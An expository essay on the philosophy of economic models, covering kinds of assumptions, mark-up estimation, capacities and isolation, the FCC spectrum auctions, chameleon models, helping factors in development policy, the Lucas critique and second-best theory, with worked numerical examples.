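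If each of the twenty factors has the value 0.1, leaving out any one of them changes the predicted benefit by 0.1 points. A school that can tolerate an error of half a point can correctly call any single factor negligible. But together the twenty factors subtract two points, which cancels the whole benefit. The school can safely ignore at most five of them at once.

The error would be smaller if some of the factors increased the benefit. If ten added 0.1 points and ten subtracted 0.1, they would cancel out and the prediction of two points would be correct. If each factor were equally likely to add or subtract, independently of the others, the error would stay within half a point about 74 per cent of the time. A modeller who has left out mainly factors that reduce the benefit cannot rely on them to cancel out.

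Factors that interact can be jointly important even if each has no effect by itself. Suppose tutoring works for pupils who have slept badly and for pupils who have skipped breakfast, but not for pupils who have done both. A researcher who studied the effect of bad sleep only among pupils who had eaten breakfast, and the effect of skipping breakfast only among pupils who had slept well, would find that neither changed whether tutoring worked.

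### Assumptions that make a problem solvable

Economists also make assumptions because they cannot get an answer without them. Hindriks (2005), in *Unobservability, tractability and the battle of assumptions*, defines a tractability assumption as the claim that a problem can be solved, or solved more easily, by making a particular assumption. His case concerns productivity growth and the mark-up, neither of which can be read off a company's accounts. Productivity growth is the part of output growth that growth in labour and capital does not explain. The mark-up is a product's price divided by its marginal cost, the cost of making one more unit.

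In 1957 Robert Solow showed how to calculate productivity growth as the growth of output minus the growth of each input, weighted by its share of costs. These shares depend on marginal cost, which statistical agencies do not publish. Solow therefore assumed perfect competition, under which price equals marginal cost. This let him replace the cost shares with each input's share of income, which is observable. He also assumed constant returns to scale, so that doubling all inputs doubles output. The cost shares then add up to one, so an economist who knows one can work out the other.

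For a simple illustration, suppose that an industry's capital stays the same and its workers receive 60 per cent of its income. Solow's measure is then

productivity growth = output growth − 0.6 × labour growth.

In a boom year labour and output both grow by 4 per cent, so measured productivity grows by 4 − 2.4 = 1.6 per cent. In a slump labour shrinks by 4 per cent and output by 2 per cent, so measured productivity grows by −2 + 2.4 = 0.4 per cent. Economists found that measured productivity growth in the American figures also rose in booms and fell in recessions.

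In the 1980s Robert Hall argued that the pattern was at least partly an artefact of assuming perfect competition. If firms can charge more than marginal cost, labour's share of costs equals its share of income multiplied by the mark-up, μ. The formula becomes

productivity growth = output growth − μ × 0.6 × labour growth.

This has two unknowns, productivity growth and μ. To solve it, Hall assumed that productivity growth is constant apart from random deviations, and chose a mark-up just high enough to remove the link with booms and slumps. In the example, he would need 4 − 2.4μ to equal −2 + 2.4μ. That gives a mark-up of 1.25 and productivity growth of 1 per cent in both years. (With real data the estimate is harder, because it requires some outside influence on employment that does not also affect productivity.)

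The same figures would also fit perfect competition if productivity had grown by 1.6 per cent in the boom and 0.4 per cent in the slump. Hall's answer depends on his assumption that it did not. He believed that productivity shocks were not an important source of booms and recessions, so Hindriks counts the assumption as a negligibility assumption for Hall. Economists who believe that such shocks drive the business cycle could accept it only to make the problem tractable, and might well reject it.

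In 1995 Werner Roeger found a way to estimate mark-ups without knowing productivity growth. Economists can calculate productivity growth from quantities or from prices and input costs. The two results should be equal under perfect competition, but in practice they differ. Roeger subtracted one from the other, which cancelled out productivity growth and left only the mark-up to estimate. Mark-ups explained more than 90 per cent of the difference. Using the same data as Hall, Roeger found substantially lower mark-ups. He still assumed constant returns to scale and a mark-up that does not change over time.

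Hindriks takes this history as evidence that economists care whether their assumptions are true, since they regard dropping a tractability assumption as progress. They have good reason to care, because such assumptions often concern factors with large effects. A ministry might start a training scheme during the slump and see measured productivity growth rise from 0.4 to 1.6 per cent in the following boom. If Hall is right about the industry, productivity grew by 1 per cent in both years, and the scheme's apparent success comes from assuming perfect competition.

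Hindriks proposes that tractability should replace Musgrave's heuristic category. Mäki disagrees, and uses examples to show that being temporary and making a problem solvable are separate properties, even though many assumptions have both. An economist may leave out foreign trade to make a calculation possible, then discover that trade was negligible anyway and may never need to be put back. Textbook authors may start with a closed economy because it is easier to teach.

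Hindriks also suggests treating all these kinds as reasons for making an assumption, which is easier to accept. One assumption can then have several reasons behind it. Solow left farming out of his calculations partly because constant returns seemed less plausible there, which is a reason of domain, but he also called the assumption "practically unavoidable", a reason of tractability.

### How the kinds relate to the Latin conditions

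The Latin terms describe how a factor is treated in a model, whereas Musgrave and his successors ask what justifies that treatment, so the two sets of terms match only in part. *Ceteris paribus* corresponds to no single kind of assumption. Hall and Roeger both held the mark-up constant, but Hindriks thinks Roeger did so because he considered its changes negligible, and Hall probably for tractability. Nurmi says that under a domain assumption the other factors may be constant or vary within a certain range, so they need not be absent. In Musgrave's own example, a government with a balanced budget may still tax and spend a great deal.

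| Kind of assumption | What the modeller claims | Nearest Latin condition | Where the match fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligibility | The factor's effect is too small to matter for the purpose | *Ceteris neglectis* | A factor held constant can also have this justification, as with Roeger's mark-up |
| Detectability | Researchers cannot measure the factor's effect | *Ceteris neglectis* | An effect too small to measure can still matter |
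| Joint negligibility | All the neglected factors together have too small an effect to matter | *Ceteris neglectis* | It does not follow from neglecting each factor separately |
| Domain or applicability | The model applies only where the factor meets a stated condition | *Ceteris absentibus* | The condition may be that the factor is constant, within a range or negligible |
| Heuristic (early-step) | A later version will drop the assumption | None | The factor may be constant, absent or neglected in the meantime |
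| Tractability | The problem is easier to solve with the assumption, or only solvable with it | None | Solow removed the mark-up and Hall held it constant, both to make a calculation possible |

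## What could justify reasoning from a false model to the world

A policymaker who knows why an economist made each assumption knows which ones to check, but still needs a reason to expect the model's result to hold where some of them are false. Often nobody has a more realistic model. Philosophers and economists have offered several justifications for relying on a false model, but they disagree about what must be true of the real situation and how much a policymaker may then conclude.

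### Studying causes one at a time

In 1836 John Stuart Mill called political economy a science of tendencies. He thought its claims were "true in the abstract" and would be true of actual events if no other causes disturbed them. He later compared such sciences with the study of tides. Scientists knew how the sun and moon attract the sea, but not enough about lesser influences such as the shape of the shore and sea floor. A harbour authority can learn from the theory that the highest tides come around the new and full moon, but it has to measure how high they rise at its own quay.

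Mill's method was to find out what each cause does by itself and then calculate what several causes do together. He took this from how physicists add forces. Hausman builds on Mill in describing economics as an inexact science, which makes true statements about its most important causes but cannot reliably predict events from them.

In one of Hausman's examples, each $1 rise in the price of a good reduces demand for it by 1,000 units, and each $1 rise in the price of a substitute increases demand by 200. Suppose a government plans to tax the good by $5 just as the price of the substitute rises by $10. If the effects add up, demand will fall by 5,000 − 2,000 = 3,000 units. The government can make this forecast even if the two changes have never happened together. This makes tendencies very attractive for policy, since new policies usually create new combinations of causes.

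The effects may not simply add up. If one price change cuts demand by 10 per cent and the other raises it by 3 per cent, the result could be 0.9 × 1.03, or 92.7 per cent of the original demand, a fall of 7.3 per cent rather than 7. Someone who knows the rule for combining the effects can still make the forecast. Hausman doubts that tendencies differ much from laws with ceteris paribus clauses, because the rule for combining causes can itself be a law.

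A more serious problem arises if a cause makes no stable contribution. Suppose the tax works mainly because people switch to the substitute. Once the substitute costs $10 more, fewer people will switch, and each $1 of tax may reduce demand by only 400 units. The tax then reduces demand by 2,000 units, but the substitute's higher price increases it by the same amount, so demand doesn't fall. Mill knew causes can behave like this. Pouring water over salt, for instance, has different effects depending on which other chemicals are present. But he simply asserted that economic causes combine as forces do, and Hausman sees no way to justify this except by testing predictions about causes acting together.

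Nancy Cartwright calls causal tendencies "capacities". On her view, a cause carries its capacity from one situation to another, so a model's assumptions needn't be true of the situation where someone applies it. Following the Polish philosopher Leszek Nowak, she describes applying the model through "concretisation", which means adding back the influences it leaves out. Some of these influences aren't part of any theory, such as the reactions between particular materials that engineers have to know about when they build a laser.

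Cartwright can answer the objection about stability by saying that a capacity needs to be stable only within some range of circumstances. This is reasonable, but the government then has to find out whether a $10 rise in the price of the substitute lies within that range, which it cannot learn from the model of the tax alone.

### Sealing off one mechanism

Mäki compares a theoretical model with a laboratory experiment. A physicist studying gravity pumps the air out of a tube before dropping a feather, and an economist studying unequal information imagines a market without guarantees or brand names. Both shield one mechanism from influences that would hide its effect, though the economist does so by assumption.

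Mäki calls this the method of isolation. According to Lehtinen's *Uskali Mäki's realist philosophy of economics*, its two main techniques are idealisation and omission. Economists who write the demand for coffee as a function of its own price alone omit the prices of tea and milk. Their model cannot describe the coffee market completely, but its account of how the price of coffee works may still be entirely true.

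The isolated mechanism can help a policymaker only if it exists in the real market and works there as it does in the model. The policymaker can then conclude that the mechanism pushes the outcome in a certain direction, but not that the outcome will move that way. Car inspections, for example, could remove one obstacle to selling good cars while others kept sales low.

Sugden objects that economists usually construct an imaginary market instead of starting with a real one and stripping it down. Mäki replies that this confuses the process of building a model with the finished product, which can isolate a mechanism however the economist arrived at it. The reply seems right, but it doesn't establish whether any particular model isolates a mechanism.

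A further objection, from Cartwright, is that many assumptions in economic models do not shield anything. Hausman reports that she and Julian Reiss call an idealisation "Galilean" if it removes a disturbance, as Galileo's vacuum does. Economists make other assumptions because they could not derive a result without them. Akerlof, for example, assumed that buyers value a car at one and a half times its quality. If they valued it at two and a half times its quality, the cars on offer at a price *p* would be worth 2.5 × *p*/2, or 1.25*p*, to them. They would pay, the price would rise, and every car would sell, although buyers would know as little as before. So the collapse of the market depends on how much buyers value the cars as well as on unequal information.

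An economist can reply by varying such assumptions and seeing which results survive (robustness analysis). This is easy with Akerlof's model, which takes a few lines to recalculate. But some philosophers think that idealisations can distort the features of the real system that matter, and that correcting the assumptions one at a time can't undo this. The comparison with an experiment is also imperfect in one respect. If a physicist's pump leaks, the feather will fall too slowly and the physicist may notice. An economist excludes factors by assumption, so the model gives no sign that a real market contains something the economist forgot to exclude.

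### Learning from invented worlds

Sugden instead treats the model as a world of its own and reasons from it by induction. If researchers had found that mild preferences about neighbours caused segregation in several cities, they would have some reason to suspect the same cause in another segregated city. On this view, Schelling's boards of coins are additional, imaginary cities. They count as evidence if they are credible, meaning that they could be real given what we know about how the world works. Sugden compares this with the credibility of a realistic novel.

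A policymaker who accepts the inference may conclude that the cause in the model is probably at work in a real city too, if the city shows the same pattern and its residents have the same kind of preferences. The strength of that conclusion depends on how closely the city resembles the model.

The philosophers Alexandrova and Northcott, in *Progress in Economics*, ask how anyone can judge whether a model world is credible. People who rely on what they already know cannot get far beyond it. Treating models as a sample raises another difficulty. Somebody who studies seven real cities may find that three do not fit the hypothesis that mild preferences cause segregation. A modeller can invent seven cities that all fit it, and a rival can invent seven that contradict it.

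Sugden could fairly answer that reasoning from one real city to another also depends on judgements of similarity, and nobody gives it up for that reason. Alexandrova and Northcott accept that credibility can help to decide which hypotheses are worth considering. That might be enough for a ministry to try compulsory car inspections in one town. They deny that it is enough to justify the policy itself, mainly on the basis of a case in which economists had to choose a policy with billions of dollars at stake.

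### The American spectrum auctions

In 1993 the US Congress allowed the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to auction licences to use parts of the radio spectrum. The FCC had previously awarded most licences through hearings and later by lottery. Auctions in other countries had already gone badly. In New Zealand the winner paid only the second-highest bid, and there was no minimum price. A student bid $5 for a licence to run a small-town television station and paid nothing, because nobody else had bid. In Australia an unknown bidder beat Rupert Murdoch to a satellite television licence and then defaulted without penalty. The resales that followed helped to delay pay television by almost a year.

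The FCC had thousands of licences to sell, covering 492 local areas, and wanted them to go to the firms that could use them best. It also had to prevent a few firms from buying too many and to help small businesses. Economists working for the FCC and for prospective bidders drew on game theory, the mathematical study of strategic choice. Their models typically assumed perfectly rational bidders with unlimited budgets and a single item for sale. Nobody had a model of the whole auction or could work out what would happen if all these assumptions were made realistic. Theorists could offer arguments about the main design questions, but few of them were decisive.

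| Question | What theorists could say | What the designers chose |
|---|---|---|
| Open or sealed bids? | Open bids show firms what their rivals think a licence is worth, so they worry less about overpaying. But open bids also make collusion easier. Nobody knew which effect was larger. | Open bids, as a matter of judgement |
| All licences at once or one after another? | Firms wanted licences for neighbouring areas. In a sequence of sales they would have to guess the later prices. But thousands of simultaneous sales might confuse bidders or never end. | All at once, with stopping rules and penalties for withdrawing bids |
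| Bids for packages or for single licences? | The answer depends on how much more some licences are worth together than apart, which nobody knew. | Single licences |

The worry about overpaying is called the winner's curse. When several firms estimate the value of the same licence, the highest bid tends to come from the firm that has overestimated it most. Firms that realise this will bid cautiously, which lowers the government's revenue.

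Charles Plott, an experimental economist at Caltech, tested possible auction rules in the laboratory from autumn 1993. In some trials the price rose continuously until only one bidder remained. Plott found that people stayed in just to make a rival pay more, at the risk of winning something they didn't want. The resulting bubbles were larger when bidders could see that rivals were still in. Plott knew of no theoretical basis for this difference. It also meant that officially hiding the information might not be enough, because if all the bidders sat in one room, the click of a key could reveal that somebody had dropped out.

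The trials also showed that the effect of a rule usually depended on the other rules and on details such as the software. Plott's team therefore had to test complete designs and retest them after every significant change. First, students were told how much each licence was worth to them and took part in mock auctions on the FCC's software. The researchers then paid the same students to look for ways to derail the auction, for instance by withdrawing and starting to bid again. Finally, a second program repeated the FCC software's calculations on the data from the mock auctions to reveal any errors.

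The FCC's seven auctions between 1994 and 1996 raised $20 billion, more than the government or the industry had expected. It is harder to say whether the licences went to the firms that valued them most, because firms keep their valuations secret. But similar licences sold for similar prices, and firms resold few of them in the following years. Prices also moved much as they had in Plott's laboratory, where the researchers had set the valuations and so could check that the right bidders won.

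Two of the theorists involved, John McMillan and Preston McAfee, gave game theory most of the credit. McMillan's account fits Cartwright's capacities well, since he describes designers who combined rules with known effects and added others to counter the side effects. Alexandrova and Northcott think this explains why the designers considered those rules, but not why they were entitled to trust the final combination. For example, theorists expected open bidding to reduce the winner's curse, but at the time no model covered licences that were worth more together. The designers also required bidders to stay active and lowered the minimum increase when bidding was slow, both to fight the curse. The theoretical result was a reason to try open bidding, but the designers relied on laboratory trials to justify using it.

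### A model as a template

Alexandrova and Northcott conclude that a model can work as an "open formula", a causal claim that leaves its conditions unspecified. For example, an auction model might supply the claim that open bidding prevents the winner's curse under some conditions. Economists first take the cause and the effect from the model. Then they propose the conditions, which may or may not include some of the model's assumptions and may include others that no model mentions. Finally, they look for an actual arrangement in which the cause produces the effect under those conditions.

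On this account, the model's assumptions do not have to be true, or even nearly true. For example, the auction designers could not make bidders perfectly rational, but they could add rules that pushed inexperienced bidders towards sensible behaviour. The tests justify the FCC's design only for bidders and licences like those tested, so a policymaker cannot use them to justify open bidding in general.

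If only the tests justify the hypothesis, one may wonder what the model contributes, since a lucky guess could have supplied the same hypothesis. Alexandrova and Northcott answer that the auction would not have been possible without modern auction theory, because the theory gave the designers the categories to start from. They admit that, on their account, each new hypothesis needs its own confirmation, but they think this drawback is unavoidable wherever economists can neither replace the false assumptions nor rely on stable capacities.

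Some policies are much harder to test in advance than others. The FCC could rehearse its auction with a few dozen students, but a central bank cannot rehearse a banking crisis. Even the rehearsals required an inference from one situation to another, because students with invented valuations stood in for telephone companies. Plott's team could defend that inference because they used the real software and later compared price movements in the experiments with those in the auction. Policymakers who have no such comparison must rely on a longer chain of reasoning, which it helps to write down.

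### Writing the argument out

In *Economic Models as Argumentative Devices*, Aydinonat treats a model as a deductive argument that can become one premise in a larger argument about the world, an idea he developed earlier with Samuli Reijula and Petri Ylikoski. The larger argument is usually not deductive. Its other premises have to come from observation, other models or judgements of similarity, and economists often leave them unstated.

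In one model of international trade, two countries make the same two goods with the same technology and trade them without transport costs. Paul Samuelson proved that wages, and the prices of other inputs to production, must then become exactly equal in both countries. Nobody expects this of real countries. But economists may still say that trade will bring wages closer together, because they think the model exaggerates a real effect. Aydinonat points out that Samuelson did not prove this weaker claim. It needs its own support, such as models with transport costs in which wages do converge, and evidence that the same mechanism operates between real countries.

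His example of policy advice uses Sam Peltzman's 1975 model, in which safer cars make fast driving less dangerous for the driver, so people drive faster and have more accidents. Someone might conclude that a safety regulation will do little good and that the government should cancel it. This argument has at least two gaps.

The first gap is that the model implies drivers respond to safety, but not how much. Suppose a seatbelt rule would save 1,000 lives a year if people drove as before. If faster driving causes 200 extra deaths, the rule still saves 800 lives. If it causes 950, the rule saves only 50. Both outcomes are consistent with the model, so the adviser needs evidence about the size of the response, and Aydinonat describes that evidence as mixed. The second gap is between the claim that the benefit is small and the advice to cancel the rule. Saving 50 lives may be well worth it if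 seatbelts are cheap, and the model doesn't include the government's aims or its other options.

An adviser can fill any gap in the argument with a premise such as "the model is a good guide to this case", but stating the premise doesn't make it true. Aydinonat's method is useful because a critic can ask what supports the added premise, which is harder when the adviser simply cites the model. The method doesn't establish how much evidence is enough for a government to act on.

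Aydinonat also worries about who has to provide the evidence. During the Covid-19 pandemic, some people argued that masks might lead their wearers to take more risks. An economist could cite Peltzman's model and demand that the authorities prove that a mask rule's benefits would outweigh this effect. Itzhak Gilboa and three fellow economists defend this general kind of criticism, which uses a theorem to put the burden of proof on those who want to intervene. Aydinonat replies that the economist citing Peltzman has offered no evidence either, only a simplified model that may not apply to masks.

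### Model platonism and chameleons

Around 1960, the German philosopher Hans Albert had complained about a similar imbalance, accusing economists of "model platonism", or protecting their models from any evidence that might count against them. One way is to retreat to the claim that the conclusion follows logically from the assumptions. That claim is true whatever happens in the world, just as it is true that all bachelors are unmarried, so it cannot explain or predict anything. Another way, which worried Musgrave, is to redescribe a failed model as a first approximation.

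Economists have done far more empirical work since Albert wrote, and there is nothing wrong with proving theorems for their own sake. His complaint still applies to an economist who offers a result as a reason for a policy but defends it only as a theorem.

Pfleiderer (2014) has this behaviour in mind when he writes about chameleon models in *Camaleones*, the Spanish edition of his essay. He has no objection to what he calls bookshelf models, which only show what follows from some assumptions, but he points out that a skilled theorist can work backwards from almost any desired result to assumptions that produce it. He calls this theoretical cherry-picking, by analogy with a researcher who reports only the data that fit. Even this can be useful if everybody knows what the theorist has done. In 1958, for example, Franco Modigliani and Merton Miller identified assumptions under which it makes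 no difference whether a firm raises money by borrowing or from shareholders. Their result helps economists see which facts could make it matter.

A model becomes a chameleon when people let it influence policy as a description of the economy but defend it as a bookshelf model when asked whether the description is accurate. Somebody proves that X follows from certain assumptions, and others begin to write that the paper "shows that X". When a sceptic questions the assumptions, they reply that all models are unrealistic, sometimes citing Friedman, or that X deserves to be taken seriously until somebody refutes it.

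Pfleiderer's main examples come from banking. DeAngelo and Stulz (2013) argued in *Liquid-claim production, risk management and bank capital structure* that high leverage, or funding mostly with borrowed money, is optimal for banks. In their model, depositors accept lower interest because they can get at their money easily, and banks can manage their risks well enough to keep the deposits safe. Deposits are then a cheap source of funds with no offsetting drawback, so banks should rely on them heavily.

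A simplified calculation shows how much depends on that last step. Suppose a bank has assets of $100 and saves one cent a year on every dollar that comes from depositors instead of shareholders. With $95 of deposits it saves 95 cents, and with $80 it saves 80 cents, so higher leverage is better by 15 cents. Now suppose there is a 2 per cent chance each year that the assets lose $10. The bank with $80 of deposits survives the loss, but the one with $95 fails. If a failure costs the rest of the economy $20, the expected cost is 40 cents a year, and higher leverage is worse by 25 cents. The first calculation contains no mistake, but it leaves out the cost of bank failures to the rest of the economy, which is the main reason governments limit bank borrowing.

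Pfleiderer calls a model that supports high leverage but leaves out nearly everything important "a bookshelf model". *Bank Leverage, Welfare, and Regulation* also criticises arguments for high leverage that leave out the potential harm to the financial system and the wider economy.

Pfleiderer proposes that people put a model through a "real-world filter" before they apply it, asking whether its critical assumptions contradict what they already know and whether it omits factors they have good reason to think important. His example is a model of spectrum auctions in which all bidders are identical and equally well informed. Such a model should be filtered out before anyone uses it to design an auction, though it may be perfectly good as theory.

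Hatcher and Minford (2023), in *Chameleon models in economics*, disagree. They argue that economists should test dubious models rigorously wherever possible instead of rejecting them in advance. They have a point, since what people think they know about the economy may be wrong. However, Pfleiderer had already answered the view that all models deserve equal standing until they are tested against data. He replied that good tests are scarce, because they need a real-world change that did not itself result from the causes being studied. Nor does anybody start with an open mind. No economist gives the hypothesis that the height of male actors determines inflation the same weight as the hypothesis that central banks do. The scarcity of tests is especially serious in banking, because the evidence that would refute a case for high leverage might be a financial crisis.

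Another defence is that a model such as DeAngelo and Stulz's, like Schelling's, can establish a possibility even if it fails the filter as a guide to policy. The banks in DeAngelo and Stulz's model borrow heavily without the taxes and government guarantees favouring debt that people often assume are the only reasons banks borrow so much. Aydinonat would count this as a "how-possibly" explanation. It gives a regulator reason to look for direct evidence of such distortions before citing high leverage as proof of them, but no reason to let banks borrow more.

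## What a decision needs beyond the theoretical result

A policy can fail even if the result behind it is correct and the mechanism described in that result operates in the real world. A condition the policy needs may be missing, or the policy may change something held constant in the result. It may also remove one problem that was limiting another.

### Helping factors

Striking a match produces a flame only if the match is dry and there is oxygen in the air. Rol and Cartwright (2012), in *Warranting the use of causal claims*, call such conditions helping factors and argue that a policy almost never works without them. For example, a welfare programme that requires people to attend a clinic will do little good in a district that has no clinics.

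Helping factors, which have to be present, are easy to overlook because a ceteris paribus clause directs attention to disturbances, which have to be absent or constant. People who state a result often take helping factors for granted. *Ladders of abstraction, support factors, and semantics in the design of policies* (Rol, 2020) describes helping factors as INUS conditions, meaning *insufficient* but *necessary* parts of a set of conditions that is itself *unnecessary* but *sufficient*. Oxygen alone doesn't produce a flame, but striking a match won't work without it. The strike, the dry match and the oxygen are enough together, although a lighter would also work.

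How well a policy works on average depends on how common its helping factors are. Suppose feeding advice adds 500 grams to a baby's weight, but only if the recipient controls the family's food, believes the advice and has enough food to share out. If each condition holds in 80 per cent of families, independently of the others, all three hold in 51 per cent, and the average gain is 256 grams. If only 10 per cent of recipients control the food and the other conditions are as common as before, all three hold in 6.4 per cent, and the average gain is 32 grams. Rol and Cartwright conclude that researchers should seldom expect a social policy to have the same size of effect in a new place. The effect can even reverse, as in the tutoring example.

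### The Bangladesh nutrition programme

In 1995 the World Bank started a programme to reduce infant malnutrition in Bangladesh. It copied the design from a project in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu and made little effort to adapt it. In both places the planners thought how families fed young children mattered more than how much food was available. The Bangladesh programme taught pregnant women and mothers about nutrition, supplied extra food where necessary and monitored the children's growth. The Bank later described the nutritional results as disappointing.

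According to the Bank's own evaluation, one reason was that the programme had neglected some of the people who decided what families ate. In rural Bangladesh men do the shopping and the mother-in-law usually shares out the food, so a mother could learn everything the counsellors taught and still have little say in what her child ate. In Tamil Nadu, by contrast, mothers controlled the food.

Rol and Cartwright think the planners described the cause too concretely. "Counselling mothers improves infant nutrition" was true in Tamil Nadu but not in Bangladesh, while "counselling the person who distributes the food improves infant nutrition" could be true in both. Rol points out that a single step of abstraction can turn a false claim about Bangladesh into a true one. Here, that step omits the detail that the person is the infant's mother, which was true in the original project but not in Bangladesh.

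Planners then have to make the abstract claim concrete again by finding out who distributes the food where they want to work. Rol and Cartwright suggest that in Mayfair, a rich district of London, it would probably be the nanny. A description can also be too abstract. "Changing what happens in the household improves infant nutrition" may be true everywhere, but planners can't use it to decide whom to counsel.

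Even with the right description, the programme would have needed helping factors. The mothers-in-law would have had to understand the advice, believe it and put the infant's welfare first, and the advice would have had to be compatible with strongly held family norms. Rol calls the search for such factors horizontal, because it stays at one level of abstraction, and the search for the right description vertical.

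Adding realistic detail to a model therefore does not always help. In a 2008 paper on policy relevance, Rol treats idealisation and abstraction as independent, and argues that an idealised model can still be valid outside its own assumptions. A more detailed model of Bangladeshi families would not have helped if it still assumed that the mother was in charge of the food. Some details could even have misled the planners. For instance, they might have adjusted for each family's average education, even though a mother's education directly affects how she cares for her child, while a father's may matter only through his income.

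Rol and Cartwright find a similar failure in Street (UK), a lender modelled on microfinance schemes in Poland and elsewhere. In these schemes a group of borrowers approves each member's project and takes responsibility for repaying the loan, so everyone has a reason to judge the projects honestly. A foundation provided £1.329 million to start the British version, which was meant to help thousands of people but reached only hundreds. Potential borrowers were varied and hard to form into groups, many could borrow on credit cards without scrutiny, and those who became self-employed could lose their welfare benefits before their businesses earned enough to live on. The board knew about international microfinance but had no local experience.

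Such factors are easier to list after a failure than before, and the British list doesn't show which mattered most. Rol and Cartwright admit that nobody can fully guarantee success. They advise researchers to start from the details of the place where the policy will operate, and to include people from several disciplines who know it. In Bangladesh, for example, a family economist might have asked who bought the household's food.

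Since some helping factors will probably remain unknown, it also matters how much harm a failure would do. Rol welcomes Leonardo Ivarola's proposal to compare the possible gains and losses before adopting a policy. Weak evidence may be enough to try a policy with much to gain and little to lose, but it is not enough for one that could do grave harm for a small benefit.

### When the policy changes what the model held constant

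A government that wants poor families to eat more potatoes might subsidise potatoes, since the law of demand predicts that people buy more of a good when its price falls, other things being equal. Take a family that needs 10 kg of food a week, has $14 to spend on it and eats as much meat as it can afford. With potatoes at $1 a kilo and meat at $3, it buys 8 kg of potatoes and 2 kg of meat. If the subsidy halves the price of potatoes, the family can afford 3.6 kg of meat and needs only 6.4 kg of potatoes, so the subsidy reduces its potato consumption by a fifth.

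A Giffen good is one that people buy less of when it becomes cheaper. Rol and Cartwright argue that no ceteris paribus clause can save the prediction by excluding the family's greater spending power, because the lower price itself creates it. Textbooks do separate the effect of the extra spending power from the rest of the price effect, by asking what the family would buy without it, but the subsidy lets the family keep it.

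People's expectations can change in the same way, as the economist Robert Lucas argued in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), in what became known as the Lucas critique. He objected to how economists used statistical models of the whole economy to compare policies. They estimated equations from past data, then put a new policy into them and left everything else unchanged. But the equations reflected decisions that people had made while expecting the old policy to continue. If people notice that the policy has changed, they have reason to decide differently, and the old equations no longer describe their behaviour.

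One of Lucas's examples is an investment tax credit, which lets companies deduct part of the price of new equipment from their taxes. Economists had forecast its effects by assuming that every change in the credit would be permanent. But governments often want to use it temporarily, to get companies to buy equipment sooner during a recession.

The difference can be large. Suppose a machine costs $100 and loses 15 per cent of its value each year, and money costs a company 14 per cent a year. Buying the machine then costs $114 by the end of the year, including the cost of the money, but the company is left with a machine worth $85. A year's use has cost $29. (Other taxes are left out here, but they would not affect the comparison.)

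A permanent credit of 10 per cent lowers the price of the machine to $90, or $102.60 including the cost of the money. It also lowers the value of the used machine to $76.50, because next year's buyers can get the credit on new ones. A year's use now costs $26.10, a saving of $2.90.

Suppose the government offers the credit for one year at a time, with gaps of five years on average, and companies know this. When the credit is available, the machine again costs $102.60, but it will be worth the full $85 a year later, so a year's use costs only $17.60. In a year without the credit, there is a one in five chance that it will return the following year and reduce the value of the used machine. This lowers the machine's expected value to $83.30, so a year's use costs $30.70. Introducing the credit therefore lowers the cost of a year's use by $13.10, about 4.5 times as much as the permanent credit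 did.

In Lucas's model, the amount of equipment companies want increases in proportion to this saving. An economist could know exactly how companies respond to costs and still underestimate the effect of the temporary credit by a factor of 4.5. Lucas thought the true factor would probably be somewhat smaller, because companies cannot adjust all their equipment within a year.

Lucas did not deny that the statistical models forecast well. An equation can predict next year's investment accurately while the government follows the same policy, but this is no evidence of what will happen when the policy changes. The companies' expectations depend on the policy, just as help at home could depend on tutoring, so an economist cannot hold those expectations constant when forecasting the effects of a change.

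The corrected calculation also makes a demanding assumption, that companies know how often the government offers the credit. Lucas accepted that economists could not reliably forecast the effect of a one-off measure whose future nobody could guess, but thought they could assess a stable rule that companies understood. Many economists responded to his critique by building models from people's tastes and the available technology, hoping that a change of policy would not affect either, but whether a particular policy does is an empirical question.

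### The theory of the second best

Economic theory specifies conditions under which an economy uses its resources so efficiently that nobody can become better off without somebody else becoming worse off. One of them is that the price of each good equals its marginal cost. In 1956 Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster proved that if something prevents one of these conditions from being met, it is in general no longer desirable to meet the others, even where that is possible. They called this result the general theory of the second best, and the best achievable outcome under the constraint is the second-best optimum. A government therefore cannot assume that it should satisfy as many of the conditions as it can.

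*Reflections on the general theory of second best at its golden jubilee* (Lipsey, 2007) illustrates this with a small country that produces one good and imports two others. Without tariffs, it would consume the right amount of each. Suppose it produces bread, imports tea and sugar, and cannot abolish its tariff on sugar, which makes people buy too little of it. If people take sugar in their tea, the country should subsidise tea, because people who drink more tea will also buy more sugar.

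If the second import is butter instead of tea, and people eat butter with bread, the best tariff on butter is even higher than the one on sugar. This is because the country already eats too much bread, since the tariff raises the price of sugar but not of bread. For an import that can replace both bread and sugar, the best tariff is between zero and the sugar tariff. Abolishing both tariffs would be best, but abolishing only the second is not the best policy in any of these cases.

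A polluting monopoly shows how the same problem can reverse a piece of standard advice. Suppose buyers will take Q units of a good at a price of

P = 100 − Q.

Each unit costs 20 to make, and its production causes pollution that harms other people by an amount h. A monopolist maximises its profit, (80 − Q)Q, by producing 40 units and charging 60. Competition would push the price down to 20, at which buyers take 80 units. If welfare is the value of the good to buyers minus the cost of making it and the harm to others, then

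welfare = 80Q − Q²/2 − hQ.

| Harm per unit (h) | Welfare under monopoly | Welfare under competition | Change from ending the monopoly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,400 | 3,200 | +800 |
| 15 | 1,800 | 2,000 | +200 |
| 20 | 1,600 | 1,600 | 0 |
| 40 | 800 | 0 | −800 |

Without pollution, ending the monopoly is right because the 40 extra units are worth 800 more to buyers than they cost to make. But each of these units also causes pollution harm of h, so welfare changes by 800 − 40h, and ending the monopoly lowers welfare if h is above 20.

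The monopolist produces too little in order to keep the price high, but the pollution is a reason to produce less. Welfare is highest at an output of 80 − h, which happens to equal the monopolist's output when h = 40. As the textbook chapter *Market Structure and Externalities* explains, a competitive market always produces too much of a polluting good, whereas a monopoly may produce too much or too little.

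A tax on pollution can backfire for the same reason. Suppose h is 30 and the government can end the monopoly, tax each unit by 30, or do both. Tax revenue counts as a benefit to the public.

| | No tax | Tax of 30 per unit |
|---|---|---|
| Monopoly | 1,200 | 937.5 |
| Competition | 800 | 1,250 |

Each measure alone reduces welfare, but together they increase it. A government that introduces competition first and leaves the tax for later may therefore do harm in the meantime, and lasting harm if the tax is never introduced.

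### Negligible for what?

An economist can neglect the pollution when predicting how competition affects prices. Neither the firm nor its customers pay for the harm, so the price falls from 60 to 20 whether h is 0 or 40. But a regulator who neglects the pollution when deciding whether to end the monopoly will make the wrong choice if h is above 20. A negligibility assumption that is true for predicting prices can therefore be false for the regulator's choice, so even a perfect record of predicting prices would not justify relying on the model for that choice.

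A factor can also greatly affect a prediction without changing which policy is best. If h is 15, someone who ignores it will predict welfare of 3,200 under competition instead of the correct 2,000, an error of 60 per cent, but will still be right to advise ending the monopoly.

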